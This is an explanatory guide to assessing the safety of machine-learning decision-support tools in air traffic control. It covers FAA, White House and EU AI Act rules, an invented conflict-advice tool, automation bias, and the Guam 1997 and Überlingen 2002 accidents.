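# Assessing the safety of AI decision-support tools for human operators in safety-critical work

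## What a safety assessment of a decision-support tool has to show

A decision-support tool is software that gives an operator information, warnings, predictions or recommendations but does not carry out the action itself. The operator is the person who controls the process and makes the decisions, such as an air traffic controller, a pilot, a clinician or a technician in a nuclear control room. Many of the newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Before such a tool enters service, the organisation that wants to use it normally has to carry out a safety assessment, which is a structured study of what could go wrong, how severe and frequent the harm would be, and what would keep the risk acceptable.

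A safety assessment has to show that the whole operation (people, procedures and equipment) is at least as safe with the tool as it was before. The tool's accuracy is only part of this. A tool that is right 99 times in 100 can still make the operation less safe if operators stop looking for the hundredth case themselves. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool without enough checking or to miss what it does not flag. A mediocre tool can make the operation safer if it catches things that tired people overlook and takes little of their attention.

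Aviation regulators take the same approach. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States, and its *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) states that the main purpose of assessing a change is to find out whether it could introduce hazards or increase the risk from existing ones. Assessors must describe the operation's mission, people, machines, management (procedures and policies) and "media" (the surrounding environment). In Europe, assessors analyse the "functional system". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning quotes the legal definition: "a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment" organised to perform a function.

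The "at least as safe as before" test compares work done with the tool to the baseline operation, which is the work as done before the tool arrives. If the baseline is dangerous, a tool can improve on it and still leave people at too much risk. The FAA therefore adds an absolute test. It defines safety as a state in which the risk of harm is acceptable, and it requires managers to reduce an existing high risk whether or not a new tool contributed to it.

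### Kinds of tool

The simplest tools only display information. Airport Surface Detection Equipment shows tower controllers where aircraft and vehicles are on the ground, and the controllers do all the interpreting. A predicting tool adds an estimate of what will happen. For example, one of EASA's use cases is a model of climb and descent rates that helps an air traffic system forecast an aircraft's path. A warning tool monitors a condition and alerts someone when it becomes dangerous, as the Low-Level Wind Shear Alert System does for sudden changes of wind. Operators also come to take the absence of an alarm to mean that there is no danger.

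Other tools put options in order. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a tool in development for tower controllers at single-runway airports. The assistant numbers each aircraft's electronic strip (the on-screen label with the flight's details) to suggest an order for using the runway. If an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected and the gap for a departure closes, the assistant renumbers the strips, and the controller can call up the reason.

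A recommending tool proposes an action but does not carry it out. The FAA's SMART system, in use around Washington since 21 September 2026, combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and recommend schedule changes. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to a national command centre, which sends them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to act, and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

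SMART also shows how easily evidence of benefit can be used in place of evidence of safety. The FAA reported that 180 flights had taken better routes with the system's help, and that each had saved about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel on average, but these figures measure efficiency. In October more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, and asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced the system's expansion to all 22 en-route centres, which handle traffic between airports. According to Ryan, that announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The agency may well have good answers, but the time and fuel savings do not provide them.

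A product often belongs to several kinds at once, and a loose description can hide which ones. Graham (2026), in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*, quotes the FAA as saying that SMART will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". To a controller, a conflict means two aircraft on course to come too close, which has different hazards from a crowded schedule. EASA classes tools that help gather and analyse information, including by prediction, as Level 1A, and tools that help choose among courses of action as Level 1B. If a system does both, the higher level applies to the whole system.

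### The vocabulary of risk

Safety assessments use a small set of terms, most of which people use loosely in everyday speech. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to flight level 330, roughly 33,000 feet. The pilot mishears and climbs towards level 350, where another aircraft is crossing.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | An aircraft is climbing above the level its controller assigned |
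| Cause | The origin of the hazard | The pilot hears "three five zero" for "three three zero" |
| Effect | The credible harmful outcome if the hazard occurs in given conditions | Two aircraft come closer than the rules allow |
| Severity | How bad that effect would be | A crew must manoeuvre promptly to avoid a collision |
| Likelihood | How often to expect that effect | Once in two million flights (an invented figure) |
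| Risk | Severity and likelihood taken together | A serious but rare near miss |
| Control | A measure already in operation that reduces causes or effects | The pilot reads the clearance back and the controller listens for errors |
| Safety requirement | A planned measure that the organisation must still put in place | A new alert that compares the level selected in the cockpit with the level assigned |

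A hazard can have several causes and several possible effects, of which an accident is only one. The effects depend on the conditions, which the FAA calls the system state. A wrong climb, for example, harms nobody in an empty sky. The assessor therefore has to state the conditions and then determine which effects are credible in them. An effect is credible if it is reasonable to expect the necessary combination of conditions to occur within the working life of a typical air traffic control system, which the FAA puts at 30 years.

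Assessors rate the severity of an effect before estimating its likelihood, so that its rarity does not lower the severity rating. They assign each effect separately to a severity class (the FAA has five, from minimal to catastrophic). A milder effect may carry a higher risk than the worst one if it happens far more often.

The distinction between a control and a safety requirement matters most for a new tool. The FAA accepts a measure as a control only if it is already part of the working system and has been shown to work. A planned training course is a safety requirement until it is in place and evidence shows that it works. Counting it as a control before then would make the starting risk look lower than it is. Likewise, "the controller will check every recommendation" is not yet a control for a new tool, because nobody has shown that controllers, however experienced, catch that tool's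 mistakes.

### Losing the tool and being misled by it

Equipment can fail an operator through loss of function, where its output is unexpectedly unavailable, or through malfunction, where it keeps giving output that is wrong or degraded. This difference can affect the severity of a failure more than anything else about it. The FAA's worked examples include failures of the glide slope, the radio signal that guides pilots down to a runway at the right angle. If the signal is lost in cloud, the pilot breaks off the approach and the severity is minimal, but if the signal is misleading in the same cloud, the pilot may follow it into the ground and the severity is catastrophic.

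For alerts the order reverses, because a false alarm is a nuisance, while an alerting system that has stopped working can delay the detection of a conflict until a pilot has to take evasive action. In all the bad cases, nobody notices the failure in time. An alerting system that has stopped working looks the same as one with no conflict to report. The FAA's examples for weather information fit this reading. A service that crews know is unavailable causes some inconvenience, while one that is running but misses bad weather can put an aircraft in danger.

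A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than a blank screen, because the operator needs some independent idea of the right answer, and forming that idea is the work the tool was supposed to save. This problem can occur even when the model has made no error. Kirwan and colleagues worked through a scenario in which the link between the Intelligent Sequence Assistant and the controller's display fails. Changes to the sequence no longer reach the screen, so the controller is left with an order that was correct a few minutes ago. An engineer might log this as a lost connection, but for the controller it is a malfunction, since the numbers are still there and still look reasonable. The analysis led the team to recommend that controllers be able to see at all times whether the system and its connection are working.

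### Where the method came from, and what learned models change

Safety assessment is much older than machine learning. Engineers on American missile programmes in the 1950s and 1960s began searching designs for hazards in advance because they could not rely on learning from one accident at a time. The US Department of Defense made the practice a standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. Civil aviation developed its own version for certifying aircraft, which requires failures with worse results to be rarer. Air traffic control borrowed from that version. The FAA derived its likelihood scale from ten years of aviation data, which it mapped to the engineering guidance for aircraft systems.

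All of this assumes that somebody specified what the equipment should do. In conventional software, an engineer writes a requirement, a programmer implements it, and a reviewer can trace a behaviour back to that requirement. A reviewer can't do this with a neural network, because nobody writes down what it should output for every possible traffic picture. Training on recorded examples determines its outputs, so the data partly replace the specification. The main challenges EASA identifies therefore include unintended behaviour, new sources of uncertainty, data that may not represent the real operation, and the limits of what people can understand about a complex model. EASA's guidance so far covers only models that don't change after approval, so an assessment under it applies to only one version of the tool.

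A learned model's errors also tend to cluster where it had few training examples, outside or near the edge of its operating domain (the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it). Suppose a model gives wrong advice once in 2,000 cases in ordinary weather and once in 20 when storms push traffic off its usual routes, and that storms affect one case in a hundred. Its average error rate is about one in 1,000, which may look tolerable, but about half of its errors occur during storms, when the controller is probably busiest and least able to check the advice.

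A tool can also fail in unfamiliar conditions because its inputs are incomplete. In another scenario from Kirwan and colleagues, flying-school aircraft arrive unannounced. They have no automatic strip and no place in the suggested sequence, so the controller has to create the strips by hand and work out where the aircraft fit.

### The conflict adviser

The running example is an invented tool called the conflict adviser. Its user, an en-route controller, is responsible for one sector of airspace and must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The tool takes in surveillance tracks, flight plans, the levels and headings the controller has already assigned, and the wind forecast. A model trained on recorded traffic predicts each aircraft's path for the next eight minutes. If two aircraft are predicted to come too close, the tool marks the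 pair on the display and suggests one change of heading or level for one of them. It cannot transmit anything to an aircraft, so the controller speaks the suggested instruction to the pilot, chooses a different one, or does nothing. Before the tool existed, the controller scanned the display, projected the tracks mentally, spotted the conflict and devised the solution unaided. A separate rule-based alarm, which stays in place, gave a last warning about two minutes before a predicted loss of separation.

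### The steps of an assessment

The FAA divides the core of the work into five phases: describe the system, identify hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. The sequence below covers these phases, and the tasks before and after them, for a tool like the conflict adviser.

1. **Establish the rules and the depth of analysis.** Find out which authority's requirements apply and how much analysis they demand for a change of this kind.
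2. **Describe the operation with and without the tool.** Set out who does what in each case, including when the tool is degraded, and test any claim that it only adds to what the controller already does.
3. **Identify the hazards and class their severity.** Consider loss of function, malfunction and the ways in which people may misuse correct output. List the causes, the conditions and the existing controls.
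4. **Estimate likelihood and decide whether the risk is acceptable.** Under the FAA's rules a change with a high risk cannot go ahead until something reduces that risk to medium or low.
5. **Measure how operators respond to the tool's mistakes.** For the conflict adviser, the likelihood of harm depends heavily on how often controllers act on a bad suggestion, and only trials with controllers can supply that number.
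6. **Set safety requirements and gather evidence that the tool meets them.** Then estimate the risk that will remain. If no measure brings it down far enough, the organisation has to revise the proposal or abandon it.
7. **Document the case and obtain acceptance of the remaining risk.** The document is often a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A responsible manager has to accept the risk before the tool goes live, and approving the document does not amount to accepting the risk.
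8. **Monitor the tool in service.** Compare what happens with what the assessment predicted. If the risk turns out higher, whoever accepted it must either accept the new level or send the assessors back to look for further safety requirements.

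## Finding out which rules apply and how much analysis is required

A developer starting an assessment has to find out which authority's rules cover the tool and how much analysis those rules require. Both depend on what operators will do with the tool's output. Developers like to call such tools "advisory" because regulators are often less strict with tools that advise a person than with tools that act automatically. The label can reduce the analysis required for a tool that sorts paperwork, but it makes much less difference for one that helps controllers keep aircraft apart.

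### How the FAA sorts changes

In the United States, the starting point is the FAA's safety manual, which staff and contractors of the agency's Air Traffic Organization must follow. Whoever proposes a change inside the organisation (the "change proponent") makes the initial decision about which category it belongs in, so a company that sells a tool supplies facts but does not choose the category.

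The proponent first decides whether the proposal counts as a change to the National Airspace System. A proposal counts if it modifies anything that could affect the safety of air traffic management, communication, navigation or surveillance. This includes controllers' training as well as equipment. An editorial correction to a handbook does not count and needs no safety analysis.

For anything that does count, the proponent describes the change and the system around it, including its boundaries, connections to other systems, the people it affects and its effects over time. The proponent then considers whether the change could introduce a hazard or increase an existing risk. If it plainly could not, a Safety Decision is enough. This short document contains the description and the reasons for finding no hazard. A brief runway closure for routine maintenance usually needs nothing more. Compliance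 with existing policy is not enough to justify a Safety Decision, though, because unexpected safety events often occur while people are switching to an unfamiliar way of working.

Changes with more potential for harm go to a safety risk management panel. A trained facilitator leads its members through the analysis in a live meeting, and they reach consensus on the risks. The FAA's list of changes that commonly need a panel includes new systems used in air traffic control, new uses for existing systems, and directives that add or change functions in "alerting and advisory systems" or "decision support tools". Calling a tool advisory is therefore a reason to expect a panel. An update to a tool already in service can also need one if it changes what the tool does.

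Individual facilities also have a simpler procedure, in which a small group describes the change and looks for hazards. The group can do this by email. If any member sees a potential hazard, the proponent must convene a panel. The FAA does not allow this procedure for new or modified equipment, so a control centre cannot use it to introduce a decision-support tool.

The conflict adviser is easy to classify. It changes how controllers find and solve conflicts, so it is a change to the national system. It could introduce a hazard, because a wrong suggestion could lead a controller to turn one aircraft towards another. It is also a new system used in air traffic control, so the proponent should plan for a panel.

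If the FAA later installs the tool at other centres, each centre may need only a Safety Decision for its own changes of procedure, provided it follows the national guidance and the guidance covers its local concerns. The guidance might not cover the concerns of a centre with frequent thunderstorms, which make a learned model's errors more likely.

### The White House rules on high-impact AI

Federal agencies that use AI must also follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It governs only the agencies' own use of AI. It covers learned models but excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so it applies to the conflict adviser and not to the older rule-based alarm beside it.

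The main obligations apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, among other things, health and safety or critical infrastructure. Vought presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of traffic control systems.

Vought allows a tool to be classed as high-impact with or without human oversight, so keeping a person in charge does not exempt it. The responsible official can rule it out by finding that its output is not really a principal basis for the decision. The official must submit that finding in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of the government's 2025 list, counts 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out,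 or about one for every four high-impact systems. Agencies clearly use this option regularly, though many of their findings may be sound.

An official might argue that the controller's own judgement is the principal basis for the decision and the conflict adviser's suggestion is only one input. Suppose that controllers in a trial issue 90 of every 100 suggestions unchanged. They may be relying on the tool, or they may have already worked out the same solutions themselves. The official would need evidence of whether controllers form their own solution before they look at the tool's. Without it, the safer course is to accept the presumption.

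Vague statements about a tool's purpose don't help much here. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reported that companies in an FAA project described its aim as easing the burden on controllers, and that one participant said it was not focused on "safety critical functions". That description may be accurate, but a tool that eases the burden by doing part of the search for conflicts performs a safety-critical function, whatever its makers intended.

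An agency with a high-impact tool has to follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions, and plan how to reduce the risks.
- Complete an impact assessment. It compares the expected benefit with the existing process, describes the data, and includes comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help to develop the tool. The person who accepts the risk must sign it.
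- Monitor performance and harmful effects during use.
- Train and assess operators on the particular tool.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Offer affected people a timely human review or appeal, where appropriate.
- Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. US Department of Transportation (2026) policy, which covers the FAA, adds that oversight should increase with the "frequency, persistence, and impact of use". A tool that a controller uses all day would rank high on all three.

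Much of the evidence for the FAA panel, such as test results and monitoring plans, can also be used in the impact assessment. Both documents are still needed, because the panel examines operational hazards in far more depth and the impact assessment also covers costs, privacy and civil rights. Some of the practices, such as letting affected people appeal, hardly fit the conflict adviser, because a passenger cannot usefully appeal against a change of heading that has already happened.

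The two sets of rules differ most on trials. Vought exempts a pilot programme from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The FAA lists tests, demonstrations and prototypes that run live in the national system among the changes that commonly need a panel. A three-month trial of the conflict adviser with live traffic could therefore be exempt from most of the White House requirements and still need the full FAA analysis. Running the tool on recorded traffic in a laboratory would probably not need a panel, because nothing in the working system changes.

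### How the AI Act reaches European aviation

The European Union's AI Act is a general law that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside body's approval, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

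These requirements mostly reach aviation indirectly, through aviation's own rules. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. This duty falls on the Commission, so developers are affected only once the aviation rules change. "Take into account" also leaves the Commission room to adapt the requirements to aviation. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law but left aviation's existing approval and enforcement arrangements in place.

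For an air traffic control tool, this indirect route is probably the only one. Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't list air traffic, so it doesn't apply to the tool even though air traffic control is critical infrastructure. The Act's list of regulated products includes the basic aviation law only as far as it concerns drones. The Act would apply directly to a similar tool for an electricity control room.

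The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 108 already applies.

Existing rules still apply to the conflict adviser during the postponement. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers air traffic services, requires a provider to notify its authority of any change to its functional system and to assess the change's safety. The authority then decides whether to review the assessment, based on how complex or unfamiliar the safety argument is likely to be and how severe the consequences of the change could be. A machine-learning tool that proposes instructions for separating aircraft is likely to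 prompt a review on both grounds.

### When assistance counts as a safety component

Article 108 requires the Commission to reflect the Act's requirements in future aviation rules on AI only where the AI is a "safety component". The European Union narrowed that term in the Omnibus. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

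A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, efficiency, convenience and similar functions. The European Parliament summarised the change as meaning that AI functions which only assist users will not automatically face high-risk obligations. The exclusion gives suppliers of advisory tools little relief, because under the next paragraph, Article 6(1b), an AI system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

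The law's explanatory preamble could mislead a supplier on this point. It gives weight to the provider's chosen purpose for the system, and it describes user assistance as outside the safety function without limiting this to non-safety aspects. Only the articles are binding, and they include both that limit and the test based on failure.

The conflict adviser qualifies on both grounds. Its purpose is to prevent aircraft from coming too close to each other, and a malfunction could show a busy controller a plausible but dangerous heading. The second ground would still apply if the developer rewrote the purpose as "reducing controller workload". A tool that only arranged the next week's shift rota would have a much better claim to the exclusion, though the developer should still check whether a bad rota could leave a sector short of staff.

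### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) provides another way to avoid high-risk classification, but only for uses listed in Annex III. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does no more than one of four limited kinds of work. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for a later assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

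The exemption rarely applies in critical infrastructure. Annex III covers a system there only if it is a safety component, and a system whose failure endangers people almost certainly poses a significant risk. The exemption can still apply to a tool that has a safety purpose but whose failures are harmless, such as software that sorts inspection reports from an electricity network by type of defect for an engineer who reads every report anyway. If the engineer began to read only the reports that the software marked as urgent, a defect it missed could go unnoticed, and the exemption would probably no longer apply.

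A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

The conflict adviser cannot use this exemption because it does not fall under Annex III. Even if it did, it would fail the test, because a suggested heading answers the controller's central question and a spoken instruction is the only step between the suggestion and the aircraft's turn.

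### Which EASA documents have legal force

EASA is drafting the specifications that will bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation. It presents its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

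A second proposal will adapt this general framework to each branch of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists laws on air traffic services, controllers' licences and ground equipment among those to amend. The second proposal will therefore matter more for the conflict adviser, because it should settle how the general standards fit into the assessment that an air traffic provider already has to make.

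EASA also publishes a concept paper with guidance on how developers might show that an AI system is trustworthy. Issue 02 dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and more advanced automation. The conflict adviser uses none of these, so these additions do not apply to it.

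| Document | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the conflict adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | In force | The air traffic provider must notify the change and assess its safety |
| AI Act, Article 108 | In force | Tells the Commission what to consider in future aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | No duty yet, but a good guide to what EASA will expect |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned | Likely source of requirements specific to air traffic services |
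| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published guidance | No duty; useful in early talks with the authority |
| Concept Paper Issue 03 | Proposal, comments closed 12 August | No duty; mostly concerns other kinds of system |

Not everything in the proposals will become law if they are adopted. The Commission makes the binding regulations, and EASA's specifications and "acceptable means of compliance" normally give developers a recognised way to meet them. A developer may propose a different way, but must convince the authority that it works equally well.

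A developer with a tool due in 2028 can't sensibly wait for the final texts, because training data and trial records are expensive to recreate. It makes sense to collect the evidence the proposals call for now and record which version of a proposal each item addresses. The safety assessment should not cite a proposal as a legal requirement or claim "EASA compliance" based on a concept paper.

### Describing the use before choosing the classification

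Probably the most common mistake is to classify the tool before describing how people will use it. A project team decides that its product is "advisory" or "not safety-critical", perhaps because the budget was based on that classification, and then writes a description that fits. The error affects later steps. If the description doesn't mention that controllers rely on the tool, for example, the assessors have no reason to ask what happens when the tool is wrong.

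The FAA requires the system to be described before the depth of analysis is decided. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that they ask applicants for the intended function, operational limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring plans before discussing approval routes in detail.

A useful description records what operators do, in enough detail for an outsider to disagree with the classification. "The conflict adviser supports controllers in conflict resolution" tells a reviewer almost nothing. A better version would state what the tool displays and which choices the controller has, and then add:

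*The controller remains responsible for scanning the whole sector, including pairs that the tool has not marked. In busy periods, the controller may have less than half a minute to consider a suggestion.*

The last sentence is invented, like the tool, but a detail like this can change the answer. It makes it harder to argue that the suggestion is only a minor input, and it affects how far the controller's check can count as protection. In the same paper, EASA suggested that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if its output is "fully and independently verified". A controller with half a minute can look for an obvious error, but that is much less than full and independent verification.

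The description also has to stay current with how the tool is used. Suppose the conflict adviser works well for a year, and a manager raises the number of aircraft allowed in the sector because controllers now have help. The software is the same, but controllers may no longer be able to handle the traffic if the tool stops. The FAA lists new uses of existing systems among the changes that commonly need a panel. Under the White House memorandum, a change in the conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading counts as a "significant modification", and the impact assessment has to provide for reassessment after one. The tool therefore has to go through the process again from the start.

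## Testing the claim that the tool only adds to human control

Project teams often argue that a tool needs only a light assessment because it adds to the operator's means of control and takes nothing away, so if it stops, operators can work as they did before. This is true of some tools, but for others it is true on the first day and no longer true a year later. Assessors have to find out which kind of tool they are dealing with before they decide how severe a failure could be.

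### The argument in full

The claim has two premises and a conclusion:

- The operator keeps every means of control that existed before the tool.
- The tool provides information and cannot act.
- So if the tool fails, the operator returns to the baseline operation, and the failure can do no more harm than never having had the tool.

Both premises seem true for the conflict adviser. Controllers keep the radar display, the radio, the flight plans and the authority to ignore any suggestion, and the tool cannot transmit to an aircraft. But the conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that operators notice when the tool has failed and that they can still work without it as well as they used to.

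A wrong suggestion puts a wrong heading on the screen that would not be there without the tool, and unlike a blank screen, it is hard to notice. The controller can always ignore the suggestion, as teams tend to reply, but being allowed to ignore bad advice doesn't help a busy controller recognise it.

The ability to work without the tool tends to fail more slowly. A means of control requires both equipment and a person with the time, skill and habit to use it. A tool can leave all the equipment in place while operators gradually lose the time, skill and habit to use it.

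### How operators lose the baseline

Sometimes people remove an old check on purpose. Suppose the local procedure tells controllers to compare each aircraft entering the sector with all the traffic already there. A year after the tool is introduced, someone revising the procedure deletes that instruction because the tool makes the same comparison. The controllers keep the same authority and equipment, but they now have less protection during a tool outage than they had before the tool was introduced.

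Managers can also use up the benefit by cutting staff or, as in the earlier example, by raising the traffic limit. Suppose a controller can safely handle 12 aircraft unaided, and managers raise the limit from 12 to 15. Each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross the sector, so at the new limit one enters and one leaves every minute. If the adviser fails, the controller has three more aircraft than is safe to handle unaided. Even if neighbouring sectors immediately cut the flow to the old rate of 0.8 aircraft a minute, the surplus falls by only 0.2 aircraft a minute and takes 15 minutes to clear. That is nearly twice as long as the eight minutes covered by the adviser's predictions, so new conflicts can develop while the sector is still too full. A higher limit may still be sensible, but the organisation has to test the new arrangement as a whole, as researchers in Sweden did in their randomised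 trial of AI-supported breast screening.

Controllers can also lose some control without anyone deciding that they should. They may look first at the pairs of aircraft the adviser has marked and give the rest of the display less attention. Those who rarely devise their own solutions may become slower at it. They may also have less time to respond when the adviser misses a conflict, because a controller who is used to seeing conflicts marked eight minutes ahead may learn of this one only from the older alarm, with about two minutes left.

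The tool may also share a data source with the check meant to catch its mistakes. The adviser and the older alarm both use surveillance tracks. If an aircraft's transponder (the device that answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude) reports the wrong altitude, the adviser may find no conflict and the alarm may stay silent. The controller, looking for conflicts by eye, sees the same wrong altitude on the display. The FAA calls a single fault that disables several components or functions together a common cause failure.

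### What the FAA's alert ratings imply

The FAA rates false alarms as Minimal but the loss of alerts as Major, the middle of its five severity classes, because late detection can leave two aircraft passing between 100 and 500 feet apart. The Major rating suggests that alerts do more than add to human control. If that were all they did, losing them should hardly matter, because controllers would go back to finding conflicts themselves.

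Controllers may have come to rely on alerts and scan less carefully, or they may scan as carefully as ever while alerts catch the few conflicts that careful people miss. The rating fits both explanations, so it does not prove complacency, but either one is a problem for the claim that the tool only adds to human control. Even if controllers return to the baseline when alerts stop, that baseline included conflicts that nobody caught in time, so "no worse than before" is a weaker claim than "no effect on safety". Once an aid has been in service for some years, the operation with the aid becomes the baseline for the next change.

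The severity of losing an aid also depends on what remains and how heavy the traffic is. When automatic coordination between air traffic facilities fails, controllers hand aircraft over manually. The FAA rates this failure as Minimal in low to normal traffic and Minor in heavy traffic, although the manual method is the same. It rates losing some information on the positions of airborne aircraft as Minimal or Minor if controllers have other sources, and losing all of it as Major.

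A panel can raise or lower these starting ratings to suit the system, so an assessor cannot copy the alert rating to the conflict adviser. The adviser's rating depends on what the controller would have left without it and how much traffic there would be.

### Guam, 1997

Each false alarm may be harmless, but a long run of them can lead people to switch an aid off. This seems to have happened on Guam with the FAA's minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is flying dangerously low. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three nautical miles short of the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

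Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then found that the warning system could not generate low-altitude alerts in almost any of the island's airspace. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes the cause as "neither a fluke nor a malfunction" but an intentional change. The FAA attributes the change to concerns about reliability. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a crash database, says that people had complained about the high rate of false alarms and that a software patch meant to fix this had made the system useless.

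If the claim were true, disabling the warning should have done no harm, since controllers could still monitor the aircraft. According to the official findings in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the approach controller did not monitor the flight after handing it to the tower, and a working system would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact. That warning would probably have alerted the controller, though someone would still have had to reach the crew in time.

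In *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468*, the NTSB concludes that the probable cause was that the captain briefed and flew the approach badly and the other two crew members failed to monitor it effectively. But it also lists the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning, and the agency's poor management of the system, as contributing factors.

The assessment of the conflict adviser should therefore cover deliberate shutdowns as well as breakdowns. If the tool produces many useless suggestions near a military training area, somebody will eventually ask to turn it off there. The assessment should establish who may approve that request, how controllers will know the tool is off, and when someone must review the decision.

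### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. The Zurich centre was controlling both aircraft, and technicians there had begun work on the computer systems about 25 minutes earlier. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

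The work put the controllers' displays into a fallback mode. Controllers could still see aircraft, but the system no longer matched new radar targets to flight plans automatically. They also lost the visual conflict alert, which normally appeared two minutes before two aircraft were due to come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other at similar heights. A memorandum from the centre mentioned the fallback mode but not the loss of this alert. The centre's manual required seven nautical miles between aircraft in that mode instead of five, but the wider margin could only help if the controller noticed the conflict.

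In principle, the controller still had the radar picture, the radio, a colleague and the telephone. The manual required a planning controller to warn the radar controller when crossing aircraft might come too close. That night one controller was doing both jobs because the other had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was also handling a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, on a different frequency at another workstation.

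Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert from their own system about two minutes before the collision. They tried to telephone Zurich eleven times, but its direct lines were down because of the technical work. Zurich still had a separate acoustic alert, which the computer issued 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody in the control room heard it, though later checks found no malfunction.

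The missing visual alert only partly explains the accident. According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that air traffic control did not notice the conflict in time and that the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's instruction to descend even after their on-board collision-avoidance system had advised them to climb. The systemic causes included the night staffing. The centre tolerated that staffing because night traffic was light, and there is no sign that reliance on the alert led to it.

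The accident still undermines the idea of a dependable baseline. One maintenance job had removed the visual alert, the flight-plan matching and the direct telephone lines, and the staffing practice had left one controller working alone. An assessor who considered each loss separately, assuming everything else was normal, could have concluded each time that the controller would cope.

### Whether a safety net may count in a safety argument

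European air traffic organisations call alerts like the one missing at Zurich "ground-based safety nets". EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, set out its policy on them in *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010). A safety net's sole purpose is to monitor traffic and give timely warning of an increased risk to flight safety. The warning may include advice on how to resolve the danger.

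Under the policy, an air traffic provider may count a safety net as one of several measures against a hazard, but never as the only one. The provider must explain the net's role, show that nobody relies on it too much, and work out what happens when it fails. The system must remain "tolerably safe" without the net. Providers should not use a net to justify a lower severity rating for a hazard elsewhere in the system.

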